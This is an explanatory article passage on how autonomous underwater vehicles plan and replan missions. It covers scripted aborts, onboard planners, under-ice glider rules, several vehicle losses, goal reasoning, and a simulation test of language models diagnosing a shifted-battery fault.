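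Decisions differ in how much planning they need and how quickly they must be made. Choosing which objectives to pursue requires considering the whole mission and can take a while. Firing a water sampler inside a thin layer of sediment requires a reaction within about a second but hardly any planning. T-REX therefore divides control into separate loops, called reactors. Each has its own planning horizon, meaning how far ahead it plans, and its own time limit for reacting.

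| Control loop | Planning horizon | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Mission Manager | The whole mission, for example 10 hours | Chooses and orders the objectives |
| Navigator | For example 60 seconds | Turns the next objective into commands such as "descend" or "get a GPS fix" |
| Vehicle control | None | Carries out the commands and reports the results |

Each loop sends goals to the loop below it and observations to the loop above it. A goal has to arrive early enough for the lower loop to plan for it. For example, if a loop needs up to 5 seconds to plan and looks 60 seconds ahead, the loop above sends it the goals due to start between 5 and 65 seconds from now. If the vehicle makes slow progress on one leg, the Navigator can often handle the delay alone, without changing the ten-hour plan.

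Inside each loop, the plan consists of timelines. Each timeline shows how one thing, such as the vehicle's position or the water sampler's state, changes over time. It covers both what has already happened and what should happen later under the plan. For example, the sampler's timeline might list the states "ready", "firing" and "ready" again, with start and end times for each.

Rules connect the timelines. One rule might require the vehicle to be at the surface during a GPS fix, and another might raise the count of used samples by one after each firing. In constraint-based planning, the software begins with an incomplete plan, adds the steps the rules require, and narrows the possible times until the plan is detailed enough to carry out.

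Suppose the vehicle must start a GPS fix within the next ten minutes, and the climb to the surface takes two to three minutes. The vehicle must be at the surface for the fix, so the planner adds a climb to the plan. The climb could take three minutes, so it must begin within seven. The planner doesn't have to choose an exact start time yet, and it doesn't have to replan if the climb takes ten seconds longer than average.

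Once a second, T-REX compares the plan with the latest observations. It can do this even while a loop is still planning, because planning runs in small steps and updates can happen between them. If an observation agrees with the plan, T-REX replaces a range of times in the plan with the actual time. If an observation contradicts the plan, the loop discards its plan and starts again from what the vehicle has observed.

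Some important states can't be measured directly. No sensor on the vehicle can directly detect that the vehicle has entered a layer of suspended sediment, so T-REX calculates the probability from optical readings. It combines the previous estimate, the chance that the vehicle has crossed the layer's edge since then, and how typical the new reading is of water inside or outside the layer.

Suppose the previous estimate gave a 20% chance that the vehicle was inside the layer, with a 10% chance of crossing the edge in either direction between readings. Before the new reading, the chance of being inside is (0.9 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0.8), or 26%. If the new reading is seven times as likely inside the layer as outside, the estimate rises to about 71%. When the probability is high enough and the vehicle is far enough from its last sampling point, a rule adds "firing" to the sampler's timeline. The planner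 then chooses a canister and issues the command.

The system ran on a 367-megahertz processor, which was slow even by the standards of the time. Planning took less than 1% of the processor's capacity on average, and the total load peaked at 25%, mostly from checking observations against the rules. When the vehicle had to replan, only the Navigator made a new plan, and only for a short stretch ahead. This is good evidence that dividing up the work keeps the computing load of planning low on a survey of a few hours. It is weaker evidence for a month at sea, where the Mission Manager would have far more objectives to handle, and McGann and colleagues called for more rigorous tests of how well the design scales up.

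T-REX later became available to other roboticists through ROS, a widely used collection of open-source robot software. The ROS documentation lists the package as no longer maintained, with support ending at the 2010 release, C Turtle. An operator who wanted to use that version today would have to maintain the code as well as write a model of the vehicle.

### Where the operators' intent goes

In the three-survey example, the operators specified the value of each survey, the resources it was expected to use and the requirement to get home, but not a route. If they had valued survey C at 7 instead of 5, the best plan from the start would have been A and C, with a total value of 17, and the vehicle would have gone to a different part of the sea.

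The British Ministry of Defence paid for one such planner through the Battlespace Access Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (BAUUV) programme, which the engineering company SEA led. *Autonomous AUV Mission Planning and Replanning*, by Woodrow, Purry and colleagues, describes an interface in which the user places goals, such as a search, a reconnaissance task or a time to communicate, on a digital chart. Each goal has a value, a duration, an earliest and latest time, and conditions for ending it.

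The planner first makes a rough plan, choosing and ordering the goals using approximate estimates of the resources they need. It then plans each task in detail, and if the detailed estimates differ, it goes back and changes the order. In one simulated test, the vehicle had enough energy for goals 1 to 4. The planner rejected goal 5 because it had a lower priority and needed more energy than was available. The planner can drop a goal from the user's list, but adding a new one would require goal reasoning.

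For the journeys between tasks, BAUUV's planner looks for the route and speed with the lowest total cost:

cost = (wₑ × energy) + (wₜ × time) + (wₚ × physical risk) + (w_d × risk of detection)

The user chooses the four weights, and Woodrow and colleagues call the balance between them the vehicle's "personality". In their example, the planner's route crosses an area of shallow water when the settings favour saving energy and goes around it when the settings are more cautious.

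Some invented figures show how the weights do this:

| Route | Energy | Time | Physical risk | Risk of detection | Cost with all weights at 1 | Cost with both risk weights at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the shallows | 20 | 6 | 8 | 5 | **39** | 52 |
| Around them | 30 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 43 | **47** |

The vehicle crosses the shallows when detection risk and energy have equal weights, and goes around when the weight on risk is doubled. Both plans are correct for the weights the user set. But a commander may have firm views about a particular stretch of water without knowing whether a point of detection risk is worth one unit of energy or two. The result also depends on who drew the risk map and how they defined a point.

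Because the planner uses a weighted sum, a large enough saving in energy or time can outweigh the risk of detection, however high the weight on detection. A cautious personality therefore can't guarantee that the vehicle will stay out of a certain bay. If the vehicle must never enter it, the user has to mark the bay as an exclusion zone, which BAUUV's planner also allows.

The interface includes its own copy of the planner, so the user can see an example of what the vehicle might do and check the goals before sending them. Once the vehicle falls behind schedule or replans, its plan begins to differ from the user's test plan. When communication is possible, the vehicle reports its position, progress and estimated battery level, and the interface uses these to estimate the current plan. Woodrow and colleagues considered the operational rules and constraints unfinished, and were preparing for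 trials in 2006.

Giving each goal a separate value can also leave out how one goal depends on another. Suppose the scientists want survey B only for comparison with survey A, and the planner values A at 10 and B at 6. If something prevented survey A, the planner would still send the vehicle to B and count 6 points for data the scientists could not use.

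## What goes wrong when a fixed plan meets weeks of surprises?

Sentry's missions last about a day, and someone listens from a nearby ship. A vehicle away for a month meets more surprises, and nobody can step in. It also has more unfinished work to lose each time the script has no good response.

### Too many branches to write down

Suppose a month-long mission has 20 decision points, such as the end of each survey, and at each one things may have gone as expected, somewhat worse, or badly. A script with a tailored continuation for every possible history would need 3²⁰ paths, or about 3.5 billion, which would take a reviewer 110 years to read at one path per second.

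Scripts stay short because they handle different histories the same way. In a table of exits like the Naval Postgraduate School's, 20 phases have only 60 exits, three per phase. Many working scripts are even simpler and respond to almost every surprise with the same abort. If only the "as expected" outcome leads to the next phase, 41 paths remain, one that completes the mission and 40 that end in an abort.

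*A Real-time Vertical Plane Flight Anomaly Detection System* (Raanan, Bellingham and colleagues, 2016) outlines how MBARI's long-range vehicles respond to component failures. If a component keeps producing bad data, the software restarts it several times and then stops using it. Operators can set the vehicle up in advance to continue with a backup or with reduced abilities. But after most component failures, the vehicle ends its mission and drives to the surface to contact the shore. If it can't reach the surface, it drops a weight.

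A plan that aborts at the first surprise is easy to write and review, but it cuts many missions short. If a mission has 20 stages and each has a 5% chance of a surprise, the vehicle completes the mission only 36% of the time and finishes about 12 stages on average. In Monterey Bay that may not matter much, because the operators can contact the vehicle by satellite and send it back to work. A vehicle 700 miles from home, or one with orders to stay hidden, may lose the rest of its mission after the first abort.

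*Online Plan Modification for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Missions* (Harris and Dearden, 2013) compares several fixed plans with a plan that could switch partway through, depending on how much battery and storage remained. In the paper's model, the switching plan's expected reward was at least as high as the best fixed plan's for every combination of starting battery and storage, and much higher for some.

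The "at least as high" part is expected because a vehicle that can switch plans can also keep its original plan. The larger gains have the same source as in the three-survey example. But Harris and Dearden built the switching plan by hand, so their result supports adding a few well-placed branches to a script as much as it supports an onboard planner.

### How much battery to hold back

Planners who script a mission also have to decide before launch how much energy to keep in reserve. Suppose a 30-day mission uses an average of 10 units of energy a day, or 300 in total, with a standard deviation of 2 units a day. The planners want a reserve of two standard deviations, which is enough about 98% of the time if energy use follows a bell-shaped distribution.

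The size of the reserve depends on whether the days vary separately or together:

| How energy use varies | Standard deviation of the 30-day total | Reserve | Share of expected use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each day independently | 2 × √30 ≈ 11 | 22 units | 7% |
| Every day in the same way | 2 × 30 = 60 | 120 units | 40% |

If energy use varies independently from day to day, good and bad days partly cancel out, but they don't when one lasting cause affects every day. Harris and colleagues say energy use is hard to predict because of currents, water temperature, vehicle faults and growth on the hull, which increases drag. Several of these can last for weeks, so planners who assume independent days may set the energy reserve far too low.

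Careful mission planners therefore plan for the second row. If the battery holds 420 units, the average mission ends with 120 unused, enough for another 12 days of work. If it holds only 300, they can schedule 21 days, compared with 27 if the days were independent. Harris and colleagues call conventional missions over-conservative for this reason.

A replanner starts with the same uncertainty but can reduce it by measuring. Suppose a lasting cause sets the vehicle's true daily rate, and daily use varies around that rate with a standard deviation of 1 unit. After four days, the average reading is probably within 1 unit of the true rate. The vehicle then needs a reserve of about 28 units for the remaining 26 days, compared with 104 if it had learned nothing.

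If a vehicle that started with 420 units of energy turns out to use 10 a day, the planner can add eight days of work. If it uses 14 a day, the planner can immediately cut two days from the schedule to keep a reserve, while the script would run for all 30 days and end with an empty battery.

These figures assume that the first four days resemble the rest. Hull growth worsens with time, and a current can appear on day 20, so a planner that relied too heavily on early readings could commit energy it would need later. A script can achieve part of the gain with a single rule, such as adding a survey if at least 380 units remain after day four. The planner's advantage is greatest when there are many possible additions and nobody knows before launch which will fit.

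### When surfacing is the wrong response

Aborting to the surface makes the vehicle safe only if the surface is safe. In open water it usually is, because the vehicle can report its position and wait for a ship. In hostile waters, surfacing may reveal the vehicle. Under an ice shelf, it cannot surface, and if it has dropped its weight to rise, it may be stuck against the underside of the ice.

The Slocum glider, a common commercial model, has two sensors that normally read 2.5 volts and drop when they get wet. In the standard software, a reading below 2 volts triggers an abort. Wang, Allsup and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Under Ice Glider Operations*, argue that the software should prohibit that abort under ice. They added a second computer and an upward-looking sonar to the glider, and wrote other responses:

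- **Leak:** The glider moves to shallower water, where the pressure is lower, and turns onto a heading that leads out of the ice. Every few dives it climbs to look for a GPS signal.
- **Low battery:** If the glider is still on its way in, it turns round at once and brings its surfacing time forward. For example, if it should turn at hour 24 and surface at hour 48 but runs low at hour 15, it now surfaces at hour 30.
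- **End of the mission:** The glider first checks for signs of ice. On one mission, it could try to surface only once the time was due, the water between 20 and 50 metres down was warmer than −1.78°C, and the sonar showed no ice more than 5 metres thick below the waterline. It then rises gently with its tail up, because the GPS aerial is in the tail, and dives again if it gets no signal.

As a mission runs late, the glider needs fewer of these signs to agree before it tries to surface. This helped in an open-water trial in June 2023, when outdated sonar readings made a glider turn back at 60 metres as if there were ice above it. The glider eventually surfaced because the rules that apply late in a mission ignored the sonar.

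Two gliders then completed six missions under sea ice in the Weddell Sea between December 2023 and January 2024, most lasting around two days. In all six, the glider surfaced at the end without hitting the ice. On one mission, the glider rose twice without getting a GPS signal and dived again each time. It got a fix on the third attempt, almost eight hours after the first.

Wang and colleagues call some of this replanning, but people had chosen every response before launch, so these are triggers. A more careful script can therefore handle a change in surroundings if its writers expect the change and the vehicle can detect it. But with three triggers and three kinds of water, the script already needs up to nine responses.

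It is also difficult to tell where the vehicle and the ice edge are. After 46 hours under the ice, one glider's estimated position was off by about 8 kilometres. The ice edge moves, and the pilots received new ice maps only every day or two. Wang and colleagues had written a rule that used the mapped ice edge, but they did not rely on that rule for any of the six missions.

*Ice Sensing Algorithms for Argo floats in the European Arctic* explains that near-freezing water is a good sign of ice in the Southern Ocean, but that operators have to retune the temperature rule for the European Arctic, where warm Atlantic water flows in. A vehicle has no similar way to detect hostile waters, because it can't measure whether the crew of a nearby boat would report it. People have to mark those areas before launch.

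An onboard planner, like a script, needs information about whether the vehicle can surface. Harris and colleagues assumed open ocean, so in their model the vehicle can always surface, end the mission and wait for recovery. Under an ice shelf, a planner using that model could try to surface where the ice makes it impossible, as a badly written script could.

The extra computer also raised the glider's average current over a dive and climb from about 0.15 amperes to between 0.32 and 0.41, even with the new sonar switched off. That takes up more of the glider's energy than the 40% reserve in the example above. Wang and colleagues suggest switching the computer on only when the glider needs it. A vehicle with a propeller already uses much more power, so the same computer would make less difference.

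### Two vehicles lost under Antarctic ice shelves

In 2005, Britain's National Oceanography Centre sent Autosub2 beneath the Fimbul Ice Shelf. The first mission there succeeded, but the vehicle became trapped on the next, mission 383. A beacon gave the team its exact location, but they had no way to reach it (National Oceanography Centre, *The Story of Autosub*). Fazackerley (2005) reported in *The ice pack may shut the door in our face* that the vehicle had tried to float to the surface under 200 metres of ice.

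*Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006) concludes that a technical failure caused the loss, but that nobody could identify the failure without examining the vehicle. The board of inquiry judged an abort command and a loss of power equally likely. It put the chance that the original fault arose in manufacture or assembly at 52%, in maintenance at 25%, in design at 14%, in operations at 7%, and from external factors at 1%.

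If Autosub2 lost power, replanning could not have helped, because a planner needs power too. If another program issued an abort, a planner that took account of the ice might have overruled it and headed for open water, but it could not have stopped a faulty connector from releasing the weights directly. Designers often keep the abort system separate from the main computer, as on Sentry, so that it works when the computer fails, but this also means the computer can't cancel a false alarm. A planner might have saved Autosub2 in some of the cases the board considered, but better connectors and assembly would have helped in more of them.

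The centre later took a more formal approach with its next vehicle, Autosub3. In *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV*, Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis (2008) had experts assess the risk of losing the vehicle in four environments, because a fault that is minor in one environment can lead to its loss in another.

There is even less evidence about Ran, a seven-metre vehicle that belonged to the University of Gothenburg and vanished in early 2024. The university's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier* explains that the team programmed its route in advance and increased the difficulty in stages. The early dives stayed near the sea floor and outside the ice, and later ones went close to the underside of the ice, so in effect people replanned between dives.

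Ran completed several dives that January. On the last dive planned for the expedition, it did not appear at the meeting point. The team searched with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones but found nothing. According to ITGC, the international research programme on Thwaites Glacier, project leader Anna Wåhlin said Ran is very likely still deep under the Dotson Ice Shelf. She suspects that it got into trouble and that something then stopped it from getting out, but nobody knows what.

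A planner might have helped if Ran met a strong current or an unexpected wall of ice while it still had enough energy to turn back. A planner would have made little difference if the vehicle lost power or got wedged. If Ran had lost track of its position, a planner would have calculated a route out from the wrong starting point. No public evidence makes any of these explanations more likely than the others, so the loss is not evidence for either design. The replacement, Ran II, is due this winter, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*.

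### The battery that shifted forward

Investigators had far more evidence after an accident in Monterey Bay in September 2013, because the vehicle came back with its records. Tethys, one of MBARI's long-range vehicles, adjusts its balance by sliding its battery forwards or backwards on a screw. The battery makes up about a third of the vehicle's weight. Raanan and colleagues report that the screw failed while Tethys was at the surface.

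At 22:22 Tethys dived with its nose more than 30 degrees down. It turned its elevators, the horizontal fins at the tail, as far as they would go, but they could not lift the nose, and the vehicle hit the bottom. The fault system did not detect the loss of vertical control until 23:15, 53 minutes after the dive began. It then inflated the buoyancy bladder and dropped the emergency weight, as designed.

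The uncrewed vehicle Tethys kept trying to surface for 27 hours but stayed underwater until it washed up on a beach 8 kilometres away and transmitted its position. Raanan and colleagues attribute its failure to surface to its propulsion and nose-down angle.

To detect such faults faster, Raanan and colleagues wrote a small program that compares the position of the elevators with the vehicle's motion. If the elevators are set to lift the nose but the vehicle keeps pointing steeply down or sinking for three consecutive five-second periods, the program reports a fault. When they ran it on the accident records, it detected the problem about one minute into the dive.

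Replanning might have helped after that, but only if the domain model included the right actions. The propeller was helping drive the vehicle into the sea floor, so stopping or reversing it might have let the extra buoyancy from dropping the weight bring the vehicle up. A planner could not have found this solution if, in its model, dropping the weight always brought the vehicle to the surface. A scripted response could have included it if somebody had anticipated that a vehicle might drive itself into the sea floor.

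The best response also depends on how far the weight has moved. Halba, Cooper and Bellingham (2026), in *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery*, reproduced this kind of fault on a simulated vehicle, mainly to test whether language models could diagnose it. In the simulation, the vehicle's centre of gravity could move forward 24 millimetres at 1.13 metres per second before the elevators reached their limit, and 40 millimetres at 1.45 metres per second, because fins produce more force at higher speeds.

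After a shift of 5 millimetres, the simulated vehicle could safely continue at either speed, so an automatic abort would have wasted the mission. After a shift of 30 millimetres, the figures suggest the vehicle could regain control by speeding up. After a shift of 50 millimetres, it had to drop its weight. Nobody has published the size of the shift on Tethys in these terms, so it is unclear which response would have suited the real accident.

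An emergency response can cause new problems. In February 2015, another MBARI vehicle, Daphne, surfaced in rough seas and could not get a good satellite connection. Two hours later it dropped its emergency weight to float higher. The operators regained contact, adjusted its balance settings and sent it back to work. But the weight had been in the tail, and without it Daphne dived with its nose more than 40 degrees down until its buoyancy bladder had emptied enough. Daphne was not in danger, and the new program detected the problem. The people who wrote the weight-drop rule had a good reason for it, but they had not planned for a vehicle to continue its mission afterwards.

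### Months under ice on a few simple rules

A long mission does not necessarily need a planner. *Networked Autonomous Systems for Persistent, Year-Round Arctic Observing* (Lee, Rainville and colleagues, 2024) describes a glider, SG196, that spent 367 days in the Beaufort Sea, north of Alaska, from September 2019 to September 2020. It operated under sea ice without human help for 233 consecutive days.

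The glider SG196's main instruction was to stay near one place. It dived once a day, and if it drifted outside a set circle around its target, it dived more often until it was back inside, because each dive also moves a glider forward. Sound sources moored in the area let it calculate its position without GPS. SG196 collected 982 profiles of the water and stayed within 20 kilometres of its target, except in January when an eddy passed through.

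The rule worked because it responded to the glider's drift, whatever the cause. An eddy, a change in the wind and a poor forecast all move the glider away from its target, and the correction is the same, so the rule did not need a separate branch for each. The list of contingencies grows much less when one measurement and one response cover many surprises.

Like SG196, the glider SG240 succeeded. It spent 281 days under ice without contact. Argo floats have no propulsion and drift while moving up and down. CSIRO's *Robot float survives Antarctic ice* (2025) describes one that spent eight months under two ice shelves in East Antarctica and measured the water from the sea floor to the ice every five days. Scientists later worked out its route by comparing the depths at which it bumped into the ice with satellite measurements. "We got lucky," said the oceanographer Steve Rintoul.

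The most useful comparison with Ran is the gliders that have also worked under Dotson. In January 2018, a team deployed three gliders and four floats there, with three moored sound sources for navigation. The University of Washington's *One year into their mission, autonomous ocean robots set record* (2019) reports that the gliders used preprogrammed navigation and made 18 trips under the shelf in the first year, reaching up to 50 kilometres from the edge. All four floats came back, one after 11 months. Two gliders were still reporting after a year. The third never returned, and one of the scientists told GeekWire it might have broken down or got stuck in silt.

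Simple rules suited these missions well. The gliders and floats did not have to choose between competing goals, and a profile taken a few kilometres from the intended place was still useful. The moored sound sources also removed one of the worst problems, the growing error in position. Ran had much less room for error because it had to work close to the ice and meet a ship at a particular place.

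Having several vehicles also helped. Lee and colleagues argue that using many vehicles can be an easier way to achieve resilience than strengthening complicated ones, and recommend equipment that is "lightweight, inexpensive, simple, flexible and many". A scientist with three gliders can lose one and still have a year of data, but a navy that sends out one large vehicle with a valuable payload can't spread the risk this way.

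## What goes wrong when the vehicle makes its own plan?

In the three-survey example, the planner seemed to do better than the script. After survey A used too much battery, it replaced survey B with survey C, brought the vehicle home and counted a total value of 15. The scientists might disagree that this was better, depending on why they wanted the surveys.

### Half of a comparison

Suppose survey A covers the exposed side of an undersea ridge and survey B covers the sheltered side, and the two are useful only when compared with each other. Survey C belongs to another project, and the operators included it to use up spare battery.

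| Surveys completed | Planner's total | Worth to the scientist who wants the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 16 | 16 |
| A and C | 15 | 0 |
| B and C | 11 | 0 |

After the overrun, the planner chose the second row. The script would have started B anyway and brought back five-sixths of it, which is most of the comparison. A planner that requires a 95% chance of success does even worse, because it picks A and C before launch, and the scientist gets nothing even when the battery had enough charge for A and B.

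The best remedy is to write the dependency between A and B into the goals. *A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Wilson and Aha, 2021) describes a planner from the US Naval Research Laboratory with two features that help.

The first is a rule that one goal must come before another, such as scanning the seabed before going back to inspect an object. This rule would stop the vehicle from inspecting the object without scanning first, but it would still let the vehicle scan and never go back to inspect.

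The second is credit for completing a quarter, half or three-quarters of a survey. With 45 units left after A, the vehicle could complete three-quarters of B for 22.5 units and still get home. But if all of B is worth 6, three-quarters is worth 4.5, so the planner still chooses C, which is worth 5. It chooses B only if somebody has assigned a joint value to A and B, in which case three-quarters of the comparison might be worth 12.

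Someone still has to notice which goals depend on each other. Ten surveys form 45 pairs and thirty form 435, and some dependencies involve three or more surveys. Operators can look for missed dependencies by running the planner ashore with one survey set to take far more time or energy than usual, then showing the scientists the resulting plan. However, this reveals only the dependencies that affect the cases they think to test.

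### A wrong model, used again

The domain model can also be wrong about the vehicle. Thierauf and Scheutz, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, analysed reports from about 450 Sentry dives. On one dive, a methane sensor mounted on the outside caused so much uneven drag that Sentry was hard to control above 0.6 metres per second. Sentry covered all the planned altitudes, but its survey lines wandered, and the operators kept later surveys at or below that speed.

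Sentry was following a script, so scripts have this problem too. A planner whose model predates the sensor would schedule a survey at 1 metre per second, but at the safe speed the vehicle could cover only three-fifths of the lines. Sentry's operators could correct the speed before the next dive, but a vehicle on a month-long mission has to use the model it left with.

Replanning does not help if the new plan uses the same wrong model. Suppose survey A used 55 units of energy instead of 40 because something had caught on the vehicle, and the extra drag increases the energy needed for everything else by the same proportion. With 45 units left, the planner calculates that C and the trip home will take 40. They would actually take 55, so the vehicle would run out of battery on the way home. It should have gone home straight after A, which would have taken 27.5 units.

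A planner can reduce this risk by comparing its predictions with what happens. According to Thierauf, Sentry's new planner, DINOS-R, records how much time and battery each behaviour uses. It also separates inferred facts from observed ones. After finishing the action "go to area A", it infers that the vehicle is in area A, so a conflicting position estimate is a warning that something is wrong.

After the overrun, such a planner could raise all its energy estimates by 37.5%. That would save the vehicle if the cause were extra drag, but if it were a strong current found only at A, the vehicle would skip survey C unnecessarily. The battery reading is the same in both cases, so the planner needs another measurement to tell them apart. For instance, extra drag reduces the vehicle's speed through the water at a given power, while a current changes only its speed over the sea floor. The software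 can use that difference only if its model includes both causes.

### Changing plans too often

T-REX's developers worried about robots that keep abandoning plans without making progress. Under water this also wastes energy. Suppose a fishing boat drifts in and out of survey area B about once an hour. Each time the boat enters, the planner sends the vehicle to area C, 3 nautical miles away, and each time the boat leaves, B looks like the better choice again. The trip takes an hour at 3 knots, so the vehicle could spend all day travelling between the two areas and survey neither, even though each decision might look sensible on its own.

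Wilson and Aha's experiment hints at this. They simulated two vehicles hunting for mines in Boston Harbor while two surface vessels moved through the area. The vehicles had four hours and a "risk budget" of 1,000 points. A vehicle 75 metres from a vessel used 50 points a second, so 20 seconds at that distance would exhaust the budget. The software replanned every three minutes and whenever a vehicle was out of position or found a new object.

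Wilson and Aha compared four methods of choosing and ordering goals with two simpler designs, one that never changed its initial plan and one that could replan but had to keep the same goals in the same order. The design that never replanned earned the most reward, although it exceeded the risk budget. Only one of the four goal-choosing methods stayed within the budget on average, and its reward was the second lowest of all six.

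Wilson and Aha suspect that the moving vessels kept making plans obsolete before the vehicles could finish them, but they did not test this. They ran only five variations of the mission, and the simulated vehicles always had the vessels' exact positions. The result does show that a planner can exceed its risk budget, because the budget applies to predicted risk and a ferry may not go where the planner predicts.

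An operator can limit how often the vehicle changes its destination, for example to once every six hours, and require the new plan to be clearly better than the old one after accounting for the time and energy the switch takes. This would keep the vehicle from changing its destination every time the fishing boat moves. The six-hour limit would also delay a necessary change by up to six hours, so the operator has to exempt emergencies. Someone then has to list those emergencies before launch, which is the same problem script writers have.

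### Old safety rules and new plans

A planner is usually added to a vehicle that already has fault-recovery code, and the people who wrote that code may have assumed that the plan never changes. Sentry, for example, drops its ascent weights when it has no survey lines left. If a new planner deleted the remaining lines and then took 20 seconds to work out better ones, the older code could find the list empty in the meantime and end the dive, even though both programs were working as designed.

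This example is invented, but Sentry's rule is real. Clashes can also go the other way. Daphne's balance changed when it dropped its emergency weight, and a planner that had not been updated would have based its next plan on the old balance.

Developers can look for such clashes by running the new software alongside the old. Before DINOS-R controlled Sentry in March 2025, Thierauf's team ran it in simulation on the same missions that Sentry was carrying out at sea with Mission Controller, and compared the results. But fault-recovery code seldom runs, so most of these tests won't trigger it. Letting the planner switch off a safety rule while it replans would prevent the 20-second problem, but the rule might then be off when the vehicle needed it.

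### When the vehicle chooses a new goal

In all these cases, people still chose the goals. Goal reasoning is the hardest case for human intent because the software can also choose what to pursue. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, explains when this is useful. Let S be all the situations the vehicle might meet and G all the goals it might have. If people could write a complete function

F: S → G

that gives the right goal for every situation, the vehicle would only have to look up the answer. Goal reasoning is for missions where nobody can write that function. For the same reason, nobody can read and approve it before launch.

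The Naval Research Laboratory's approach is called goal-driven autonomy. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, presented an early version, and the laboratory later adapted it for an undersea vehicle. In the first sea test, a vehicle surveying an area met a vessel that might be hostile. The software worked through these steps:

| Step | What the software does | What happened in the test |
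|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Predicts the state after each action | It expected to survey without meeting another vessel |
| Discrepancy | Compares the prediction with observations | It received a report of sonar pings |
| Explanation | Looks for a cause | It concluded that a hostile vessel was in range |
| New goal | Proposes a goal and gives it a priority | It proposed going to a safe point, with high priority |
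| Goal management | Chooses the goal with the highest priority and plans for it | The vehicle retreated, then resumed the survey when the pings stopped |

The software also treated engine noise without pings as a discrepancy, but attributed it to a harmless vessel and continued the survey. To avoid false alarms, the planner predicted a range of acceptable values for each reading instead of a single number.

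The vehicle responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and then in all six trials in Chesapeake Bay, three with a hostile vessel and three with a neutral one. The bay trials used a real vehicle, a 19-kilogram Iver2 running the software on a single-core processor on board, but the other vessel was simulated. The software received reports already labelled "engine noise" or "active pings", so it did not have to pick out pings from the noise of the sea. The missions were short, and the vehicle stayed at the surface or 0.75 metres below it, in calm water. Wilson, McMahon and colleagues (2018) describe the work as preliminary and the scenario as "notional".

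The test showed that a small onboard computer can run the whole process, but not that this has an advantage over a script. People had decided in advance that pings meant a hostile vessel and that the vehicle should then retreat, so a script with one trigger could have produced the same retreat.

A vehicle's plan can go against its operators' intent when the vehicle misidentifies what it has detected or when its priorities don't suit the mission. For example, a vehicle programmed to retreat from hostile vessels might mistake its own recovery ship's sonar pings for a threat and move away from the people trying to collect it. Even if the vessel is hostile, retreating may be a mistake. A commander who needs a safe channel through a minefield by dawn might accept the loss of a small vehicle, while one whose vehicle carries secret equipment might not.

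Aha notes that most goal-reasoning software departs from an operator's commands only when it cannot consult the operator. A submerged vehicle cannot consult its operator for most of the mission. Aha calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained" and wants guarantees that changes of goal will be consistent with the operator's intent.

Operators can constrain the vehicle's planning with a list of approved goals, each with its own limits. The list might allow the vehicle to retreat, report or continue, but not to follow another vessel it encounters. A commander can then read which goals the vehicle may choose and the limits on each. However, the vehicle may still choose badly from the list, and it can't add the right response if that response is missing.

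### Asking a language model what went wrong

The software in Chesapeake Bay could use only the explanations its developers had anticipated. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, might recognise a fault that nobody had written into the vehicle's rules. In September 2026 Halba and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported a test of this idea, using their simulated version of the Tethys balance fault in a simulator called SPAR.

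Conventional software controls the simulated vehicle until a detector picks up something abnormal. SPAR then sends the language model the mission's objectives, recent sensor readings, the state of the fins and propeller, and engineering reference material. The model returns a ranked list of possible causes and a new mission file that either continues the mission or aborts it. Another program checks the file before the vehicle runs it.

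The fault moved the vehicle's centre of gravity forward by 5 millimetres, which its fins could counteract, or by 50, which they could not. It occurred either during the descent or while cruising at a constant depth. Halba and colleagues tested four models with three versions of the prompt, running each combination of fault, model and prompt ten times, for a total of 480 trials. They used a separate language model to grade the diagnoses and ordinary code to check the decisions against the physics.

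| Model | Cause among its top three | Continued after small fault: cruise / descent | Aborted after large fault: cruise / descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 (frontier model) | 85–90% | 93% / 90% | 100% / 33% |
| nemotron-nano-12b-v2 | 60–78% | 3% / 7% | 97% / 83% |
| gemma4:12b | 30–42% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss:20b | 10–28% | 53% / 27% | 93% / 80% |

Of the three smaller models, nemotron was the best at finding the cause of a problem, but it almost always aborted when it should have continued. The gpt-oss model made the best decisions even though it was the worst at finding the cause. It often decided early that the elevator was broken and based its calculations on that, although the readings showed the elevator moving as commanded. An operator therefore can't assume that a model with a good explanation will also choose the right action.

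The gemma4 model aborted every time, just as a script that aborts after any anomaly would. It was correct 50% of the time, averaged over the four situations, compared with 79% for gpt-5.5, 63% for gpt-oss and 48% for nemotron.

gpt-5.5 did worst during descent, which its average result obscures. A descending vehicle is supposed to point down and get deeper, so the fault is harder to detect. After 30 large faults during descent, gpt-5.5 aborted 10 times and continued 20 times with a vehicle that could not raise its nose. After 30 small faults in the same phase, it saved 27 missions that an automatic abort would have ended. If both faults were equally common, the model would be the better choice during descent only if endangering the vehicle were less than about 1.35 times as bad as losing a mission. Few owners of a large vehicle would accept that ratio. During cruise, the model was clearly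 better than an automatic abort.

Using a language model at sea would add other problems. A submerged vehicle cannot contact a frontier model on a remote server, and hardware for even a small model can more than double the idle power use of a vehicle like Tethys. The smaller models typically took 45 to 250 seconds to respond on a desktop graphics card. A vehicle pointing 30 degrees down at SPAR's descent speed would sink 33 to 180 metres in that time.

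Halba and colleagues therefore want the conventional software to put the vehicle in a safe state while the model works, and to check critical decisions with fixed rules. For example, a rule could force an abort if the elevator is at its limit and the nose still won't come up. Such a rule would probably have caught many of gpt-5.5's mistakes during descent. But somebody has to write a rule for each kind of danger, and the language model was meant to handle faults nobody had anticipated.

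Language models can also overestimate a vehicle's abilities. Ellis, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations*, asked three models whether a vehicle could map a structure and test its anodes, the metal blocks that protect it from corrosion. The vehicle had no mechanical arm, so it could do only the mapping. Without a list of what each task required, the best models gave the right answer in two out of five attempts. With the list, gpt-oss was right all five times, but Qwen2.5 was right only once.

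### Checking each new plan

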